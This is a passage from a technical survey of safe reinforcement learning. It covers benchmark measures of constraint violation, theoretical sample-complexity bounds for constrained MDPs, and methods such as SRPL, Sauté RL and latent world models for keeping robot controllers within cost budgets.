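C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps. Applied to single episodes, the measure gives 0 for learner A, 0.2 for B, 0.9 for C and about 0.04 for D. It doesn't let low-cost periods offset high-cost ones, but averaging the costs beforehand can. *CRAX* logs costs once every million steps, or about every 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If each logged value is an average over many episodes, B's costs of 35 and 15 appear as 25 and its score drops to 0.

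Dividing by the length of training also means that extra episodes with no cost lower the score. If C trained for 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000 and incurred no cost in the extra 9,000, its score would fall from 0.9 to 0.09, although the total harm would be the same. The total harm is the score multiplied by the budget and the number of episodes.

*CRAX* applies both measures to four methods at the easiest level. P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, in which a robot circles a point inside a bounded arena. On two of the eight tasks, however, the methods tied because none ever exceeded the budget. Even ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the budget on those two, so they are weak tests of safety. Where either Lagrangian method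 exceeded the budget, the PID version exceeded it by less.

The difference in safety between training and the finished policy is clearest on Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot should move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods finished within the cost budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it during training. P3O finished with a cost of 19.3 per episode, but its average excess during training was more than the budget itself. With episodes of at most 2,000 steps, this excess totals more than 6 million units of cost over the run.

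FOCOPS kept within the budget on this task but barely learned. Its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. A robot that hardly moves can avoid every violation, so cumulative violation needs to be read together with reward.

### How many training runs to compare

The same algorithm can give very different results depending on its seed, the starting value of the random number generator in a training run. *CRAX* repeats every method with 20 seeds on all eight tasks and tracks the 95% confidence interval of the final reward and cost. On average, the interval is about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further seeds narrow it less. With ten, it is about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. On the hardest tasks it is still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learn a useful policy.

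Three runs that agree can give false confidence. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and later ones did not. If one run in five fails to learn, there is a 51% chance that three runs all succeed. Their scores then give a narrow interval around a value that leaves out the failures, with no sign that any are missing. The chance of missing the failures drops to 11% with ten runs and about 1% with 20.

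Given these figures, the efficiency scores of 0.51 and 0.48 are probably too close to rank the two Lagrangian methods. Classifying final policies as safe or unsafe can be just as unreliable, because many methods learn to use nearly the whole budget. On the easiest version of Point Goal, where a robot moves between goals among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe with a final cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS counts as unsafe with 25.1.

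An average over seeds can also hide a dangerous run. If nine runs never exceed the budget and the tenth exceeds it by 250 per episode, the average excess is 25 per episode. Someone training a single real robot could get a run like the tenth, so it would help to report the worst run alongside the mean.

### Simulated cost and physical harm

A benchmark's designers choose its costs, which may have little to do with damage. In one *CRAX* task, a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the ground, and each step with a forbidden foot on the floor adds to the cost. This tests whether a learner can follow a rule, but breaking the rule would hurt nobody. On Humanoid Velocity, the cost covers only speeding and a fall ends the episode, so a humanoid that falls immediately is recorded as very safe.

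A cost can represent physical harm more closely if it reflects severity. In the race-car task of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the cost of hitting an obstacle is the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at 2 m/s costs four times as much as one at 1 m/s. *WAtcher* (2026), which tests a safety monitor on a real robot arm, counts events that an observer or a sensor can check: a toppled bottle, a cup falling off the table, and gripper-table contact above 15 newtons.

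Much of the recent hardware data comes from policies that have finished training. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) measured 10.04 constraint violations per second on a real Unitree H1 humanoid running a policy trained with safe reinforcement learning. A safety filter cut this to 0.80 per second. The filter's constraints include limits on joint position, speed and torque as well as collisions, so a violation isn't necessarily an accident. Mestres and colleagues also used a real humanoid and a small drone, but only to run policies already trained in simulation.

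Reports of learning on real robots may describe accidents without counting them. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a software agent writes programs for robots and revises them after mistakes. One robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning. Another hit a camera with its elbow, and a third mistake overloaded a robot's wrist and stopped the machine. The agent turned each mistake into a rule for its later programs. Without a count of accidents or hours of operation, readers cannot compare its safety record with another learner's.

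The race-car experiment comes closer to what is needed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy prepared in a simulator. It repeated the training with five seeds and reported the cost after every round. The average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final reward was roughly twice that of the starting policy. The published curves show means and standard errors across the five runs, so individual attempts may have exceeded the budget.

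## How many trials constrained learning needs in theory

Theorists try to prove how many episodes are enough for any task of a given size and how much harm a learner can do during training, whereas an experiment shows how much harm one learner did on one task. Most theoretical results are for CMDPs with a finite number of states, S, and actions, A. An episode has H steps, each with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1.

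Let Rₖ and Cₖ be the expected reward and cost of the learner's policy in episode k, d the cost budget, and R* the highest expected reward of any policy within that budget. Over K episodes,

regret = Σ (R* − Rₖ)

total constraint violation = max(0, Σ (Cₖ − d))

Regret is the reward that the learner gives up because it doesn't know the best policy from the start. If total regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, the average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The violation total here lets episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare offset episodes that violate it.

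*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) considers two standards for the learner's final policy. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward may fall short of R* by up to ε and its cost may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may fall short by the same amount, but the cost must not exceed the budget. In both cases the learner must succeed with high probability.

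### Learning with a price on cost

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues first estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action in each state leads to each next state. Estimates for rarely tried actions are unreliable, so the learner adds a bonus to the reward of each action and subtracts one from its cost. After N visits, the main part of the bonus is proportional to √(v/N), where v is the variance of the estimated future reward or cost. Rarely tried actions therefore appear to have higher rewards and lower costs than the data suggest, so the learner tries them more often.

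Subtracting from costs makes the learner underestimate a policy's cost. Under strict feasibility, it compensates by planning with a tighter budget, d − Δ, while under relaxed feasibility it plans with a looser budget, d + τ.

To find a good policy within the planned budget, the learner puts a weight λ on cost and computes the policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost. This is an ordinary MDP problem, which it can solve backwards from the last step. If the policy's cost exceeds the budget, the learner raises λ, and otherwise lowers it. These are called primal-dual updates because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. After many rounds, the learner picks one of the resulting policies at random for the episode. Practical Lagrangian methods use the same kind of weight with neural networks.

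The learner updates its model only when the visit count for some combination of state, action and step has doubled. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it updates fewer than 200,000 times in 12.8 million episodes. The doubling rule also limits how many visit histories the proof has to cover, which lets Liu and colleagues avoid a loose step in earlier proofs.

Dropping constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that the algorithm needs is

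relaxed: SAH³/ε²

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy. The table uses S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.5.

| Standard | Slater constant ζ | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Any | 12.8 million |
| Strict | 10 | 51.2 million |
| Strict | 1 | 5.12 billion |
| Strict | 0.1 | 512 billion |

At 100 commands per second, an episode of 20 steps lasts 0.2 seconds. Meeting the relaxed standard then takes about a month of continuous operation, and meeting the strict one with ζ = 1 takes about 32 years.

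In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better. Learning an MDP without constraints already takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. The strict bound matches a lower bound for learners with a simulator that they can start from any state and action. That lower bound also applies to learners that can only run whole episodes, because the simulator could reproduce those episodes. Particular tasks may be much easier than the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) aims for bounds that reflect this, with regret that depends on how much the results of safe policies vary and how hard it is to identify unsafe actions.

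### Why a thin margin is expensive

The tightened budget makes the strict standard take H²/ζ² times as many episodes as the relaxed one, or 400 times as many when H = 20 and ζ = 1.

Suppose the learner wants to cut the expected cost of the best policy by Δ. It can do this by following the safest policy in a fraction q of episodes. The safest policy costs ζ less than the budget, so this saves at least qζ when the best policy uses the whole budget, and q = Δ/ζ is enough. In those episodes the learner may lose all of the reward, which is at most H, so tightening the budget by Δ can reduce the expected reward by up to ΔH/ζ. To keep this loss within ε/2, the learner can tighten the budget by at most

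Δ = ζε/(2H)

With the numbers above, Δ is 0.0125. The learner's error in estimating costs can be at most this large, whereas under relaxed feasibility it can be as large as ε/2 = 0.25. Estimating costs 20 times as accurately takes 20² = 400 times as much data.

If the safest policy is only just within the budget, tightening the budget even slightly forces the learner to follow that policy most of the time. The margin Δ must then be tiny, and the number of episodes needed becomes very large. Choosing a looser budget or making the safest policy safer can therefore save more data than improving the algorithm. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, so the designer must know something about the safest policy before learning begins.

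### A safe average of unsafe policies

Liu and colleagues' learner returns a mixture of the policies from all K episodes, including the earliest. "Zero violation" means that the average expected cost of this mixture is within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 1,000 policies, 100 with an expected cost of 19 and 900 with an expected cost of 9. The mixture's average is exactly 10, which counts as zero violation even though 100 training episodes had an expected cost of almost double the budget. Each time the finished controller runs, it has a 10% chance of drawing one of those 100 policies.

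*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds total constraint violation, both when episodes below the limit can offset those above it and when they cannot. It states that neither bound implies safety in each episode during learning. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* limits expected cost at every step, but allows violations during exploration and bounds only their total.

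### What a known safe policy buys

A learner that must be safe from the first episode needs prior knowledge, usually a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre.

The algorithms in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* had no such baseline, and both their regret and violations grew in proportion to √K. A year later, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) kept regret proportional to √K and eliminated violations by estimating costs pessimistically. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented that method and found it so pessimistic that it chose the baseline for long stretches and learned very slowly.

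Their own algorithm, DOPE, runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes to collect initial data. It then searches for the policy with the highest reward, assuming the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data and adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. For costs it does the reverse of Liu and colleagues' algorithm, adding a penalty where data are scarce. With high probability, a policy that meets the budget with these inflated costs also meets it with the real ones.

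The DOPE+ algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduced the bound on regret to H^2.5 × S√(AK)/m, where m is the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget. For an average loss of at most ε per episode, K must be about S²AH⁵/(ε²m²). With the same numbers as before and m = 1, this is 512 billion episodes, which is 100 times (a factor of S) as many as Liu and colleagues need for a strictly safe returned policy. The extra factor of S may come from the proof rather than from the safety requirement, since Liu and colleagues trace similar factors in the earlier work to the loose step that they avoid. In practice, the algorithm can learn in far fewer episodes than its bound requires. In a test with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes.

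A designer without a safe policy may still have a model of the parts of the system that matter for safety. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) uses such a model to keep the learner within its constraints throughout training.

### Safe in expectation from the first episode

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how the guarantee changes as the learner knows less. If it knows a safe policy and that policy's cost c₀, it can make every episode safe in expectation. Before each episode it computes a pessimistic cost c for the policy it would like to try. If c exceeds the budget d, it runs the safe policy instead with probability

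ψ = (c − d)/(c − c₀)

With c = 16, d = 10 and c₀ = 4, the probability is one half, and the expected cost is at most 10.

In the first episode the learner has no data, so it assumes the largest possible cost, which is 20 when H = 20. It then runs the safe policy with probability 62.5% and otherwise chooses its actions uniformly at random. This counts as zero violation under the theorem because the expected cost is at most 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 20 = 10, which is within the budget of 10. A drone would have a 37.5% chance of flying on random commands in its first episode. A smaller budget would reduce that chance, for example to 0.5% if the budget were 0.1 and the safe policy had no cost.

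If the learner knows the safe policy but not its cost, it first runs that policy repeatedly to measure the cost, so every episode in this phase is safe. With one constraint on the total cost, the proof limits this phase to at most about 8H² log(4T/δ)/m² episodes, where T is the planned number of episodes, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and m is the margin. With H = 20, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,600 episodes for m = 6 and about 58,000 for m = 1.

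A learner that knows neither has to find a safe policy by trial and error. It concentrates on reducing costs until the data show that a mixture of its policies is within the budget, and only then starts to pursue reward. All later episodes are safe with high probability, so total violation stops growing.

The total can still be very large. The search takes on the order of H⁴S²A/ζ² episodes, which is 6.4 billion for the example with ζ = 1, and the theorem allows a violation in every episode.

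### Shrinking the safety margin over time

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents another way to keep total violation nearly constant, without letting safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones and without a known safe policy. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the budget from the start by a margin that shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. The margin shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, and after some point it covers all of them, so violations stop. FlexDOME also steadies the primal-dual updates, which otherwise swing above and below the budget, so its guarantee can cover the latest policy instead of a mixture of all policies so far.

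The margin reduces reward for as long as it is in place. Regret over K episodes grows in proportion to K^(5/6), so the average loss per episode falls only in proportion to K^(−1/6). Halving that loss takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for an algorithm whose regret grows as √K.

The guarantee is again weakest early in training. The proof allows every episode before a certain point to violate the constraint by the maximum amount, and the number of such episodes includes a factor of H⁹, which is 512 billion for H = 20.

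Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its violations stayed near zero, while those of two other primal-dual methods kept adding up. To avoid excessive caution, they multiplied the margin from the theory by 0.00001. The tests support the idea of a shrinking margin, but the theorem doesn't cover the margin they used.

### When practice on similar tasks helps

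In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) get the safe starting policy from a simulator. They use meta-learning, in which a learner practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one faster. The practice tasks differ in, for example, friction, and violations do no harm because the tasks are simulated. Training produces a list of policies, each nearly optimal for some of the tasks, and one cautious policy that is safe for all of them.

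On the real system, the learner starts with the cautious policy. It then mixes in the most promising policy from the list, giving it a small probability at first. If the average rewards and costs differ too much from the simulator's predictions, the learner drops that policy and tries the next. Otherwise, it raises the policy's probability. With high probability, every mixture meets the constraint on expected cost if the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

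The number of real trials depends on how varied the tasks are. Ni and Kamgarpour measure this by the number C of sample tasks needed for almost every possible task to lie close to one of them. They work with a discount factor γ, which makes about 1/(1 − γ) steps count. Again dropping constants and logarithms, and writing ζ for a safety margin that one policy achieves on all the tasks, the bounds are

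with practice: C/(ζ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

from scratch: S²A/(ζ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶)

Practice therefore lowers the bound if C is less than S²A/(1 − γ). With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, this limit is 800,000. Two tasks count as close only if they differ by less than about ζε(1 − γ)³, which is 0.0000625 for ζ = 1 and ε = 0.5. If the tasks are spread evenly along a single dimension of length 1, C is roughly 16,000 and practice helps a great deal. If they are spread over two such dimensions, C is roughly 256 million and the bound is worse than for learning from scratch. Tasks that cluster around a typical case need fewer samples.

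Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on C in the worst case. In their test on a 7-by-7 grid with clustered tasks, their method learned faster than three others that also keep exploration safe, including DOPE+.

### From tables to continuous systems

A drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation are described by 12 continuous numbers. Dividing each into just ten ranges gives a table of 10¹² states, for which even the relaxed bound is about 10¹⁷ episodes. The bounds for tables are not useful for such a system because they treat every state as unrelated to its neighbours.

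Theory for continuous systems has to assume some structure. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* assumes that a small number of features determine the transition probabilities. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* assumes known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and on how complex the dynamics are.

The most precise results for continuous states concern linear systems with quadratic costs. The system follows

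xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where x is the state, u the input, w a random disturbance, and A and B are now unknown matrices. A drone hovering near a fixed point behaves approximately like this. The cost is a quadratic function of state and input, such as squared distance from the target plus squared effort. It is the quantity to minimise, and the safety constraints are separate limits on x and u. There are no episodes, so regret accumulates over T steps of one continuous run.

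The best achievable regret over T steps grows as √T without constraints, but results from 2019 and 2021 with constraints at every step reached only T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that these results compare the learner with the best safe linear controller, whose input is always a fixed multiple of the state. The best safe controller of any kind can do far better, so low regret against the linear one may not mean good performance.

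In the second part of that work, Schiffer and Janson (2025) achieved √T regret for systems with a single state variable. They compare the learner with controllers that are linear until the state nears its limit and then change the input to keep it inside. When the constraint affects the best controller, learning is faster than without any constraint. Under a linear controller, u = −kx, the data determine only the combined effect A − Bk, but changing the input rule near the limit produces data from which A and B can be estimated separately.

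*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) reached √T regret for any number of state variables. Its algorithm estimates A and B, and chooses how widely the states and inputs should spread around the target. It first picks the spread with the lowest cost under favourable assumptions about the system, then moves it towards the spread of a known safe controller until the constraints hold despite the remaining uncertainty.

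The earlier multidimensional results assumed bounded disturbances and kept the system within its limits for every possible sequence of them. Hutchinson and colleagues allow normally distributed disturbances, which have no upper bound, so they can only require each constraint to hold with a set probability at each step. At 99%, a drone could spend an average of 36 seconds per hour outside its limits. Their method also needs a controller that is known in advance to keep the system stable and satisfy the constraints with some margin. As in the CMDP results, the bound gets worse as that margin shrinks.

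## What the controller observes

The results for linear systems assume that the learner observes the complete state at every step. Real controllers receive only a state representation, which is the raw or processed sensor data that their designers pass on. If it leaves out something that matters for safety, the controller can't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones.

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and can brake at 4 m/s². At 5 m/s it needs 3.1 m to stop. At 12 m/s it needs 18 m, so even under full braking it hits the wall at 8 m/s. A controller that observes only the car's position has to give the same command in both cases. To be safe at 12 m/s, it must always start braking 18 m from the wall, and a car that arrives there at 5 m/s then stops almost 15 m short of the wall.

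More training doesn't help if the controller can't observe speed. Suppose half of the cars reach the 10 m mark slowly enough to stop and the other half are going too fast. Without their speeds, the outcome looks random, and the data will show that full braking from there fails half the time, however many cars crash.

A controller that remembers past sensor readings can sometimes use them to estimate a quantity it does not measure, such as speed. Two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart differ by 0.5 m at 5 m/s and by 1.2 m at 12 m/s. If each reading can be off by 5 cm, however, the estimated speed can be off by 1 m/s. A car with an estimated speed of 8.5 m/s seems to need 9 m to stop, but it could be going 9.5 m/s and need 11.3 m.

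### Grouping states by danger

A representation can also make learning safer and faster by treating equally dangerous states as alike. For the car, this can be done with the margin x − v²/(2a), which is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A car 10 m away at 5 m/s has a margin of 6.9 m, and so does a car 24.9 m away at 12 m/s. Dividing position and speed into 100 ranges each gives the learner 10,000 combinations to learn about, while dividing the margin into 100 ranges leaves only 100 cases. The learner can then apply what it learns from one crash to every combination in the same margin range. The grouping is wrong if the road is wet in places, because a car there needs more room to stop than the formula assumes.

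Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, use similarity to learn about risky actions from safe ones. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The designer gives the learner a function α, which matches each outcome on the practice rope to one on the real rope, and a bound Δ on how much the probabilities differ:

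Σ | T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′)) | ≤ Δ

Here T is the probability of a transition, s and a are the state and action on one rope, s̃ and ã are their counterparts on the other, and the sum runs over all next states s′. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is zero.

The learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe, and knows which actions cause immediate harm. It has to discover which harmless-looking actions lead to harm later, such as a step that makes the walker lose balance. It first plans a route to the goal under favourable assumptions. If every step is in the safe set, it follows the route. Otherwise it practises safe actions that resemble the unproven steps, and adds those steps to the set once it has established from the data that there is a safe way back from them.

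With high probability, this learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The proof needs a known minimum probability τ for every possible outcome, so that a finite number of trials can reveal them all. With τ = 0.1, a possible outcome has less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 44 trials. The proof also requires a close enough analogy for every step of the way back.

Roderick and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with islands surrounded by dangerous squares and in a simple platform game. The method never reached an unsafe state. Three learners without the safety check averaged between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states, even though they used the same analogies. The proof depends on the analogies being correct. Practice on an indoor rope, for example, gives no information about gusts between buildings.

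### Leaving out what safety does not need

Simão gives an exact condition for when a model of the safety constraints can ignore information. A designer can merge two states if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. The car's position alone does not meet this condition. The cost 10 m from the wall may be zero at either speed, but the faster car will be in a different position at the next step.

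In one of Simão's test problems, a taxi must not run out of fuel. The state consists of the taxi's location and fuel level, and the passenger's location and destination. The passenger doesn't affect fuel use, so the safety model can leave out both passenger features. The designer gives this smaller model to the learner, which still has to learn the rewards and the rest of the dynamics.

Simão's algorithm, AlwaysSafe, computes two policies before each episode. One uses only the safety features, and its expected cost is guaranteed to be within the budget if the model built from those features is correct. The other uses all features and can earn more reward, but it relies on estimated dynamics. AlwaysSafe therefore uses the second policy only if its expected cost is within the budget under all dynamics consistent with the data. A variant plans with smaller and smaller budgets to find a policy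 that passes this test.

In two small test problems, this variant reached the best possible reward without exceeding the budget in expectation, while the version that only chose between the two policies stayed below that reward. The taxi problem was harder because its budget was zero. The algorithm had no smaller budget to plan with, so it kept to the policy that ignores the passenger, which never violated the fuel constraint but performed the task poorly. The other learners solved the task after violating the constraint in early episodes.

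The saving also depends on the problem. In a grid world with a cliff, the cost depends on both coordinates, so the safety model has to include the whole state, and the designer has to supply the complete dynamics in advance.

### Learning how close a violation is

Designers often don't know which features matter for safety. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues propose SRPL, a method that learns a measure of danger from the controller's own experience.

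A learner that receives heavy penalties early on may come to treat every state as dangerous. It then stops exploring and never collects the data that would correct its estimates. Mani and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world where the learner has to cross an island without entering the water. The learner could see the whole grid, so its observations contained everything it needed. After early failures, however, it rated nearly all moves as bad and went back and forth between two or three squares until time ran out. To correct this overcaution, the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its input. With this addition, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal.

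In a separate test, erasing what the learner had learned so that it would explore again caused many more failures without improving performance much.

SRPL replaces the ready-made distance with a prediction. After each episode, the software labels every visited state with the number of steps to the next violation. If a robot hand drops a pen at step 100, the state at step 88 gets the label 12. If no violation follows, the label is a fixed maximum of 40 or 80 steps, depending on the task. A neural network then learns to predict from the state the probability that the label falls in each four-step bin, so a 40-step maximum gives ten probabilities. The software appends these probabilities to the state before the policy chooses an action.

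During training, the network's loss for each state is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct bin. If 30% of visits to a state lead to a violation within four steps and the rest never lead to one, the ideal prediction is 0.3 for the first bin and 0.7 for the last. A predicted average would not show this difference between an immediate risk and a distant one.

The labels depend on how the controller behaved after each state, so a poor early policy makes states look more dangerous than they are under a better one. Mani and colleagues discard the oldest episodes for this reason. They keep some episodes from earlier policies because the current policy visits only part of the state space, and training on its episodes alone gave worse results.

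In one task, a simulated hand with 24 controllable joint angles has to turn a pen to a given orientation. The algorithm CPO dropped the pen an average of 6,667 times during training, across five seeds. Adding SRPL reduced this by 28%, to 4,797 drops, and raised the final reward from 4,154 to 7,176. In simulated driving, the total cost of collisions fell from 2,715 to 1,997, and the success rate rose from 9% to 47%. These are large gains, but training still involves thousands of failures, and the network must be trained on some failures before it can predict any.

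The network may not have to be trained from scratch for each task. Mani and colleagues trained the network on a button-pressing task and reused it unchanged on a navigation task, where CPO learned faster. A network trained on the navigation task gave better final performance because the hazards there had a different layout. Further training of the reused network closed most of this gap.

SRPL works poorly when a violation comes long after the mistake that caused it. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. Once the system enters the track, it can no longer avoid that state, but the network rates the entrance as safe. The same would happen to a car moving at 12 m/s, 17 m from a wall. The car needs 18 m to stop, so it is already outside the safe set, but under full braking it would not hit the wall for another 2.3 seconds. At 100 commands per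 second that is 229 steps, far beyond a maximum of 40 or 80 steps. SRPL also ignores severity, so a scrape and a fatal crash get the same label if both are ten steps away.

### Adding the remaining budget

Danger can also depend on what has already happened in an episode. With a cost budget, a robot that has spent most of it should act differently from one in the same place that has spent nothing. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining budget z to the state:

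z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

where d is the budget, cₜ the cost at step t and γ the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, γ is 1 and z is simply what is left.

A second paper by the group, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), illustrates the need for this. A robot can reach its goal by two paths that cross inside a hazard zone, and either path is within the budget. Suppose the budget is ten steps in the zone. The first path has eight steps in the zone before the crossing and two after it, while the second has two before and eight after. A robot that switches from the first path to the second at the crossing spends 16 steps in the zone. If the controller observes only the robot's position, it can't tell at the crossing whether taking the second path would keep it within the budget.

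Sauté RL also changes the reward. The learner gets its usual reward while z is at least zero and a fixed penalty at every step once z is negative. With an infinite penalty, the best policy would stay within the budget in every episode, apart from events of probability zero, if such a policy exists. This is much stronger than the average limit in a CMDP, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

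They also tested the penalty without giving the policy its remaining budget as an input. On the double pendulum, the policy couldn't adjust to how much budget remained, so it left much of it unused and performed considerably worse. On a single pendulum, the input made little difference. Every episode began in nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given moment was similar across episodes.

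The guarantee applies to the finished policy, and Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté RL does not address violations during training. Their second paper aims to reduce these violations by starting with a strict budget and loosening it. After each round of training, the software compares the measured cost with a scheduled budget. It raises the budget for the next round if the cost was well below the schedule and lowers it if the cost was above. They had noticed that strict budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. Their experiments suggest that the schedule makes training safer, though it doesn't eliminate violations.

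The remaining budget z carries little information if the budget is zero or a single violation. In the pen task, a drop ends the episode, so z has the same value at every earlier step, whether the grip is firm or slipping. Mani and colleagues suggest this is why Sauté RL dropped the pen 9,100 times, more often than CPO. Adding SRPL's predictions cut the drops to 6,316. On two navigation tasks with a budget of 10, where z falls gradually, Sauté RL had the lowest cost rate of the four standard algorithms they compared, though it earned less reward than CPO.

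A larger budget does not make Sauté RL reliable. In *CRAX*, a PPO-based version with a budget of 25 finished within that budget on three of the eight tasks at the easiest level, two at the middle level and one at the hardest. On most tasks it behaved much like ordinary PPO.

### Learning from images

A lidar can directly measure the distance to a hazard with a laser. A controller that uses camera images first has to learn what a hazard looks like and how its size in the image relates to distance, and it may violate constraints while it learns. Mani and colleagues compared three sensors on a navigation task, using CPO with and without SRPL.

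| Sensor | Final reward, CPO | Final reward, with SRPL | Cost per 1,000 steps, CPO | Cost per 1,000 steps, with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 | 11.63 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Depth camera | 3.78 | 9.44 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| Colour camera | 2.54 | 8.13 | 20.0 | 17.0 |

Plain CPO earned less reward and had a higher cost with each step from lidar to colour images. By these values, SRPL reduced the cost by about 7%, 13% and 15% respectively, which is less than the percentages printed in the paper. For the colour camera, the reduction of 3.0 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of the cost with or without SRPL, so the gain in reward is better established than the gain in safety. The colour camera with SRPL gave a higher final reward than lidar without it.

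*CRAX* tested four algorithms on 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from images, not even PPO, which has no constraint to satisfy, so safety was not the only obstacle. On the other three tasks, every algorithm earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with state vectors, and even less with the outside camera. The algorithms designed to stay within the budget also had more trouble doing so with images, especially from the outside camera. With that camera, none of them learned to push a block to its target.

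These results come from the easiest level. A real robot sending 100 commands per second would need about 58 days of continuous operation to collect the 500 million steps of one training run. *CRAX* did not test any method that learns a model of the system, which is one way to reduce the data needed to learn from images.

### Predicting in a compressed state

A latent world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how that list changes under each command. Many models also carry information forward from earlier images, so the latent state can include quantities that a single image doesn't show, such as speed. If the model also predicts reward and cost, a policy can train on sequences that the model generates, where violations are harmless.

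LAMBDA, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), works this way. It alternates between two phases:

1. **Learning from stored data.** The software updates the world model on recorded sequences of images, commands, rewards and costs. It then generates imagined sequences from the recorded states, estimates their future reward and cost, and updates the policy and the weight on cost.
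2. **Acting.** The policy controls the actual system for a while, and the software adds the results to the stored data.

*SafeDreamer* follows the same cycle, but it can also choose commands with a planner that weighs predicted reward against predicted cost at each step.

Neither algorithm makes the first trials safe. *SafeDreamer* fills its initial dataset with a random policy, and LAMBDA uses either a random policy or existing recordings. On a real robot, random commands would cause the accidents that the model is meant to predict. Even later in training, the imagined costs are only as accurate as the model, which may underestimate them when the policy moves into unfamiliar states.

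Later work has extended the approach. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) also combines planning with a learned policy. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy entirely from recorded data, using a world model that predicts safety and compressed future bird's-eye views. This training causes no new accidents, but the predictions go untested until the policy is deployed. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a video world model to robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and learns its safety signal from data rather than using a hand-written rule.

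Two other methods try to account for errors in the latent state. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, and the method measures how close the current latent state is to that image. This works only for images that the world model saw during training. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans commands that should satisfy the constraints despite prediction errors. It predicts latent states without reconstructing future images.

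Both methods use conformal calibration, which sets a margin from errors on data kept out of training. With 99 such errors, a margin equal to the 95th smallest has at least a 95% chance of covering the next error. This guarantee holds only if the next case is statistically similar to the earlier ones. A controller that is still learning keeps changing which states it visits, so a margin calibrated on earlier data may be too small.

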